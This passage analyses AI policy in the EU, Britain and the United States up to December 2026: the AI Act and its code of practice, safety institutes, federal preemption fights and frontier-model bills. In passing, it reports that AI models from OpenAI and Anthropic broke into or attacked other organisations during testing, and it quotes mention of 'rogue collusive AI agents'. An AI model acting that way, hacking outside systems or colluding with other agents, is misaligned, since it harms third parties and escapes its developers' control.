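California's legislators dealt with catastrophic risk in one bill and with present harms in others. The European Union (EU) covered both in a single law, the AI Act, and exempted open-source developers from parts of it. Britain passed no general AI law and instead set up a government institute to study the technology's most serious dangers.

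The AI Act resembles what Abbott called a division of labour, though this is an interpretation that no published study appears to have made.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted uses of AI by their danger to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The final act bans some uses. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person.

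A longer list of "high-risk" uses includes hiring, credit scoring, border control and much police work. A company that sells a hiring program must examine its data for bias, document how the program works and make sure a person can overrule it. Public bodies and some private ones must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. A program that predicts reoffending, such as COMPAS, would be high-risk, or banned if it judged people only on their profile or personality. These rules follow the ethics community's view of AI risk fairly closely.

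The first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Parliament and the member governments added them later, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recounts. Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Safety researchers usually prescribe testing and security. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though the Commission can change the figure or designate smaller models.

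Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation, but they still have to respect copyright and summarise their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. A similar exemption for open-source AI systems does not apply to banned or high-risk uses. Openness therefore never outweighs the other two communities' main concerns. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, licences that restrict very large users, such as Llama 2's, do not qualify as open source.

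### The negotiations of late 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all developers of foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. The Commission and Spain, which chaired the talks among member governments, preferred stricter duties for only the most powerful models. At a technical meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

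The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation". Companies would publish a technical description of each model, including the results of bias studies, Agence Europe reported. They would face no penalties at first, according to Euractiv (2023). The governments argued that the danger came from uses of AI, not from the technology, as Ng would argue in California a year later.

Two start-ups had lobbied hard for this position. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, was only months old, but its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Germany's Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded that the two start-ups and the large technology companies had captured the policymaking process. It pointed out that Aleph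 Alpha had opposed any regulation of models themselves in its lobbying papers, a position the German government then took up. When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, Green members of the Parliament asked whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

The result only partly fits the charge of capture. After a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, negotiators provisionally agreed on terms close to the Commission's compromise. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but the Parliament lost the fundamental-rights checks it had wanted for foundation models. Most models faced only transparency duties, and open-source models got the further exemption, which Open Future welcomed as important in *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 was then above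 the threshold for systemic risk. Mistral's chief executive called the act "perfectly manageable". OpenAI, which had lobbied in Brussels since 2022, also avoided having its models classed as inherently high-risk.

The three expert communities were mostly on the same side in this dispute. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, listed the AI Now Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Future, which promotes openness, among the groups that wanted requirements for these models. The centre argued that a company building on someone else's model often has too little bargaining power to get the information it needs. The main opposition came from companies and from governments that hoped to have successful AI companies of their own.

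### What counts as a systemic risk?

The act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and could do widespread harm, including to fundamental rights. Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If every language model, large or small, gave lower marks to job applicants who write in a minority dialect, the harm could be enormous. But on a strict reading, the risk would not be systemic, because it is not specific to advanced models.

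In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) think this reading misuses the term "systemic risk". In finance, systemic risk depends on how one failure spreads to other institutions, so even a small bank can start a crisis. They argue that if many employers and lenders rely on one biased model, its errors can distort decisions across whole sectors. They prefer the EU's law on large online platforms, which lists fundamental rights and elections among the systemic risks that platforms must assess. Their argument is strong for a model that many institutions share, but the computing threshold would still miss such a model if it was small.

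The dispute became practical when independent experts began drafting a code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the act. The first draft, in late 2024, included large-scale discrimination among six systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and privacy were on an optional list.

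The drafters argued that other parts of the AI Act and other laws dealt better with those risks. The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that most of those laws would not apply to the model itself. A company that makes a hiring program, for instance, must manage the program's risks but may be unable to correct a bias in the model it is built on. CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for newer models, bias can grow with capability, which weakens the case for treating the two separately.

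Children's rights campaigners, researchers and AI policy groups sent a joint letter of protest to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), also rejected the argument that the code should follow companies' existing safety frameworks. Most of those frameworks left out discrimination, as Silva and Oduro also found later, so copying them would have let companies decide what the law covered.

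The final code, published in July 2025, was a compromise. Developers must always assess the same four risks and must also look for others, including what the European Commission (2025) calls "risks to fundamental rights". But each company decides whether such a risk is systemic in its own model, which gives it some freedom to conclude that the model's biases are not. In the act's rules on high-risk uses, legislators chose the uses themselves, so an employer cannot decide that hiring is harmless. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the legislators' choice as an abstract assessment of risk, made in advance.

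The code also gives companies deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cyberattack, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws on fundamental rights. The deadlines presumably reflect how quickly each kind of harm could spread rather than how severe it is, since companies have less time to report a cyberattack than a death.

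About 26 companies signed the code at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies had signed. Companies that refuse must still comply with the act and show their compliance in other ways. Mistral's signature suggests that at least one developer of open models found the code acceptable.

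### Whose rules took effect first?

The act applies in stages, and a 2026 amendment changed the timetable. The middle column, again an interpretation, shows whose concerns each provision most resembles.

| Provision | Closest community | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | AI ethics | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | AI safety, with exemptions for open source | August 2025 |
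| Commission's power to enforce those duties | AI safety | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | AI ethics | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | AI ethics | December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | AI ethics | August 2028, delayed from August 2027 |

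Most of the rules the ethics community cares about will be the last to apply, although its bans were the first. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed those rules, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Companies had also complained about the cost. The official explanation is plausible because the rules for general-purpose models avoided both problems. The code took the place of technical standards, and the Commission alone supervises the developers, so 27 governments did not each have to set up an authority. Lobbying may still have affected the length of the delay.

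The amendment also met some of the ethics community's demands. More companies may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias. The new ban on sexual images covers programs made to produce them, and programs that could foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues had found that open models pose a high marginal risk of this harm. Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the system, including whether it was open source.

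Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order their withdrawal and fine companies up to 3 per cent of annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October it asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about an incident in which its models attacked three other organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the first test of enforcement. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could begin in December or January.

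The companies may have a defence, because the act exempts research on models before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the act covers such research. If they are right, European law has much the same gap as California's SB 53. Even so, Europe is preparing its first cases over hacking by AI agents a year before the act's rules for programs used in hiring take effect.

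### Bletchley and the British institute

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy.

Two days before the summit, the Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated a letter to Sunak from more than 100 organisations and individuals. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that marginalised the people AI affected most, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm and people refused a loan because of their postcode. They also complained that a few large companies were squeezing out small businesses, a concern similar to the open-source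 community's fear of concentrated power.

The government had invited some critics, including the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. The complaint was therefore more justified on behalf of workers and affected communities than on behalf of ethics researchers. But the organisers had chosen frontier models as the subject, so the ethics researchers who attended were discussing another group's concerns.

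At the summit, Britain turned an existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its founding plan included tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and for effects on society such as biased outputs and discrimination. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech".

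Putting bias and free speech together suggests that ministers had American politics in mind, since many American conservatives regarded work on bias as censorship. Britain also wanted closer cooperation with the Trump administration on technology, but neither point proves why it made the change. The institute still studies loss of control, so most of the safety community's concerns remain in its remit, while the ethics community's part was removed. Existing British regulators can still act on discrimination and misuse of personal data.

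The institute has technical staff and access to unreleased models, but it relies on companies' cooperation, whereas the Commission can compel them to cooperate and fine them if they refuse. Britain adopted the safety community's methods without the legal powers that many in that community want.

### The later summits and a shared report

The governments that hosted later summits dropped "safety" from the name. South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the drafters of the European code later drew on documents of this kind. The Paris summit focused more on jobs, the environment and open technology, and its backers announced $400 million for a new public-interest AI foundation. The United States and Britain refused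 to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

This gave ethics and open-source advocates more of the agenda, but the hosts also wanted investment. France used its summit to announce €109 billion of spending on AI, most of it private. The new names therefore reflect governments' hopes for economic growth more than a victory for either community.

The most inclusive product of the Bletchley summit is probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies. The first full edition, published in January 2025, divided risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions included both bias and loss of control. The report defined systemic risks much more broadly than the European code's drafters did, including unemployment, environmental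 damage, loss of privacy and dependence on a few companies. It also discussed the benefits and dangers of open-weight models.

Because the report did not rank these risks or recommend particular policies, people who disagreed about priorities could all use it. The groups that wrote to Virkkunen quoted its statement that several harms, including biased outputs and sexual images made without consent, were "already well established". Ethics advocates thus used a report with "safety" in its title, led by a prominent safety researcher, to argue against a narrow definition of risk. The second edition, in February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems and dropped the separate section on bias.

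## How has the dispute shaped federal AI policy in the United States?

Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so federal policy has depended mainly on who ran the White House and the Commerce Department. People from the AI ethics community wrote the first major policy statement in 2022. Safety researchers gained a government institute in 2023, and supporters of open models and light regulation had the most influence in 2025. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model.

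### Two agendas in one order

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Alondra Nelson led the work and Suresh Venkatasubramanian helped to write it. The Blueprint, which had no legal force, listed five protections for people judged with the help of software. Systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have control over their data, know when and why a system is being used on them, and be able to reach a person who can correct mistakes. The Blueprint used "safe" in its everyday sense, and one of its examples was a program that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis, which performed much worse than its designers had reported.

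President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had more force and covered a wider range of concerns. It directed agencies to prevent discrimination by AI in housing, public benefits and federal contractors' hiring. It also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. California's legislators later adopted the same threshold. Politico reported that RAND, which had received funding from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the reporting rules.

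The ethics and safety communities could both gain from the order because different departments carried it out. Housing officials wrote guidance on biased tenant screening, which did not interfere with Commerce officials' collection of test results. This was a loose division of labour in Abbott's sense, because neither part depended much on the other.

The safety community gained more in federal institutions. In November 2023, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. They feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. His qualifications were hard to dispute because he had helped invent the standard method of training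 models from human feedback, so his critics objected to his associations. The department appointed him in April. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

### What the Trump administration kept

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Republicans had promised this in their platform six months earlier, arguing that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That description fits the order's provisions on discrimination better than its reporting rules, but Trump revoked both. In March, Wired reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the AI Safety Institute's outside researchers, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". The new officials evidently saw the rival AI ethics and AI safety communities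 as one camp.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI nevertheless kept testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and was also given the job of assessing foreign models. As in Britain, the new name left out "safety" but much of the safety community's work continued, while the ethics community's work ended.

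The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the open-source community's clearest success in Washington. It called for better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and left the decision to release a model openly to its developer. The planners' motive was strategic, since they thought open models might become global standards in business and research, and they wanted those standards to be American. This reasoning has little to do with Stallman's belief that people should be free to change the programs they use, and it would lose its force if officials decided that open American models were helping China. Under Biden, the Commerce Department had already advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

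The plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, but it proposed research on how to understand and control AI systems, which safety researchers had wanted for years. Safety researchers' proposals succeeded when officials could present them as national security measures.

### Who may regulate AI, Washington or the states?

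In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Senator Ted Cruz, Andreessen Horowitz and other supporters of a moratorium argued that 50 sets of rules would hold American companies back in the race with China.

The clause was broad enough to threaten both Colorado's law on discrimination by AI and the frontier-model bills then before legislators in California and New York. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, testified against it, Encode campaigned against it, and Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*. Other opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, trade unions, children's groups, country musicians who wanted to keep Tennessee's law against imitations of their voices, and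 Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

Senators rewrote the moratorium clause to pressure states through federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted with Blackburn after their deal collapsed. The vote was still a heavy defeat for an industry that had asked for the clause.

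The moratorium's opponents did not have to agree about AI. Republican governors were defending their states' powers, and unions were defending rules on workplace surveillance. State authority can therefore be interpreted as what Abbott called a hinge, an issue that brings rewards both in politics and in the contest among experts.

Congressional leaders tried to attach a similar clause to a defence bill that autumn and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the Commerce Department considered burdensome, and it singled out Colorado's discrimination law on the grounds that it might force models to produce false results. An executive order cannot cancel state laws, and little more than a week later New York's governor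 signed the RAISE Act on frontier models. Some state Republicans also departed from Trump's position. Gizmodo noted that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had proposed a "Citizen Bill of Rights for Artificial Intelligence" late that year, a title very close to that of the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights.

The fight resumed in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and report accidents to CAISI. OpenAI proposed a similar exchange in a blueprint the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint would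 have written the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stopped the states from going further, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism".

Critics on both the left and the right objected to the draft. The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal", and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

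Obernolte and Trahan came back in July with the FRONTIER Act, which had a much narrower override of state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and set rules for their own purchases. The bill would have displaced the state laws that safety groups had fought for and spared most of those that ethics groups cared about. By contrast, Trump's order had threatened Colorado's discrimination law first.

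### An administration that mocked safety and practised it

In early June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, which set up voluntary security reviews of frontier models and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. But later that month the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences to give foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models, and the company switched two models off in response. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the directive as the first direct use of American export controls on the weights of AI models.

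The administration's words and conduct diverged further after Coxon's resignation in September. The White House joined the backlash and adopted its slogans against effective altruism, as did industry campaign groups that Johnston identified as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. But by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

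The safety community had long called for outside audits and checks before release. The administration adopted both while telling its supporters to distrust the people who had proposed them. The community's ideas thus advanced much further than its public standing with the party in power. The slogans were also politically useful because they linked regulation with Democrats and their donors shortly before an election.

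### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides raised money for super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance Leading the Future, which had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead that effort.

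These sums were raised or promised early in the campaign and are not final spending, but they show how far ahead the industry's groups started. They also show that the contest was partly between AI companies, since a candidate who took the "pro-safety" side could benefit from a frontier developer's money.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The AI policy news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, though AI had not seemed to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The groups' records are a poor measure of their influence, because campaign groups often support candidates who would have won anyway, and this was a good year for Democrats of all kinds. But the industry's spending clearly did not make Congress afraid of the subject, since within a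 month members of both parties were offering stricter bills than any introduced before the election.

### The bills of December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals. Sponsors from both parties proposed it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

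All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table's row on open-weight models gives the inferred effect of each bill's main provisions on a developer that publishes its weights.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model? | The Commerce Department | The commerce secretary, with emergency powers almost at once | The Commerce Department |
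| Does release need approval? | No, and there are no binding federal safety standards | No licence, but the model must meet federal standards | Yes |
| Who tests models? | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| What would happen to open-weight models? | Developers could publish unless the government intervened, but no order could recall the copies | Developers could publish only models that met the standards, and might be liable for harm to third parties | Developers would need approval before they published |
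| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The July version of FRONTIER described most fully how such a system might work. It covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties increased with their size. All of them had to publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years also needed a safety framework and an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending, had to let an independent verification organisation examine their records at any time.

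The verification organisation would have judged whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. Two competent evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much medical progress would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The bill would also have had the government license these organisations. None of the three expert communities has ever had a licence, so this would have been the first step towards the protected jurisdiction that doctors and accountants have. An annual report to Congress would have examined whether the evaluators were independent of the industry.

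If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it had 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, and could renew the suspension only with new findings. A developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary had to justify the order. Disobeying the order could cost $10 million a day for each violation. Anthropic's leaked draft would instead have required the department to persuade a court before acting.

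Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim used to work for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so his ranking reflects what safety advocates want from a law. Someone mainly worried about concentrated power might rank the bills in reverse.

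In October Hashim had feared that Anthropic's weaker draft could shut out stronger regulation. That had not happened by December.

None of these bills would do much about a biased hiring program. FRONTIER's July text defined catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model that denied a million people a fair chance at a job would not have met this definition. States are likely to write most American rules on discrimination by AI, so the ethics community's main gain is the survival of state laws.

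### What open-source developers object to

In June 2026, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, and the writer Kevin Xu argued against restricting such models. Their argument came after that month's first executive order and before any of the three bills. They feared that new rules could ban open models, either deliberately or by accident. Linux had broken Microsoft's hold on servers and now runs most cloud computing, and they expected open models to restrain Anthropic and OpenAI in the same way. In their view, Anthropic had already shown what a dominant company might do by making its best model less capable when customers used it to improve someone else's model.

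Their safety argument relied on the usual comparison with open software. They conceded only that the security of very capable open models was "worth monitoring", which is less than any of the bills would require.

The three bills differ in how likely they are to cause the accidental ban that the open-source community fears. As of July, FRONTIER's size limits would have exempted most university groups and start-ups from audits, and developers would not have needed permission to publish. Under MONITOR, the risk of a ban would depend on what the regulator required before approving a model whose safeguards any user could remove. The SAFE AI Act raises the question, which Californian legislators faced in 2024, of whether a developer is liable for a copy of its model that others have altered. If developers are liable, few companies would publish a frontier model, but if they are not, a victim might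 have nobody to sue except an anonymous user.

The bills could therefore undo much of what the open-source community won in 2025, even if they contain no clause against openness. The companies that signed July's open-weight letter have an obvious reason to fight over the details, and most volunteers will have to rely on those companies to do so.

### What moved policy?

Party politics best explains the changes of 2025. Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and they did so within hours of taking office, without waiting for new evidence about AI. The arguments between ethics and safety researchers had no visible effect on the decision.

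The legislative push began before the incidents of 2026, but they explain much of what followed. Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft in June, and they proposed FRONTIER only two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Legislators then began to ask for more. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to FRONTIER because of the break-in (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Jacobs cited the same kind of incident as a reason for the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

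The September warnings added urgency. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. Johnston noted that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI's importance to the public had risen more in a week than in the whole previous year. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he had been hearing about the "existential threat to humankind" for years. The emergence of "rogue collusive AI agents" had made that argument for acting more pressing.

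The election seems to have mattered more for state laws. In mid-September, after both the incidents and Coxon's resignation, the senators negotiating a bill still planned to override these laws. The negotiators, Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, also discussed a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A month after the Democrats' victory, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. The timing is consistent with the election having an effect but doesn't prove it, because Maloy, a Republican, also wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards, and opponents of preemption had been winning since 2025.

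One event in the same negotiations counts against the distraction argument. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety, so a present harm took time away from catastrophic risk.

Safety researchers contributed mainly by having proposals ready. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political moment coincide. Safety researchers could not choose the moment, but they had spent years developing computing thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside evaluation, and these were available when legislators wanted a bill. If the same incidents had occurred when legislators had only the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to draw on, Congress would probably have started with discrimination, privacy and the right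 to an explanation.

The rivalry between ethics and safety advocates is hard to find in the congressional record of late 2026. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent Senate leaders a joint letter asking for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen, Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter described the risks of advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential", and mentioned protections for children using chatbots among other measures that deserved attention. By signing, consumer and civic groups accepted the safety community's view of the risks, and safety groups defended the states' right to go further on other issues.
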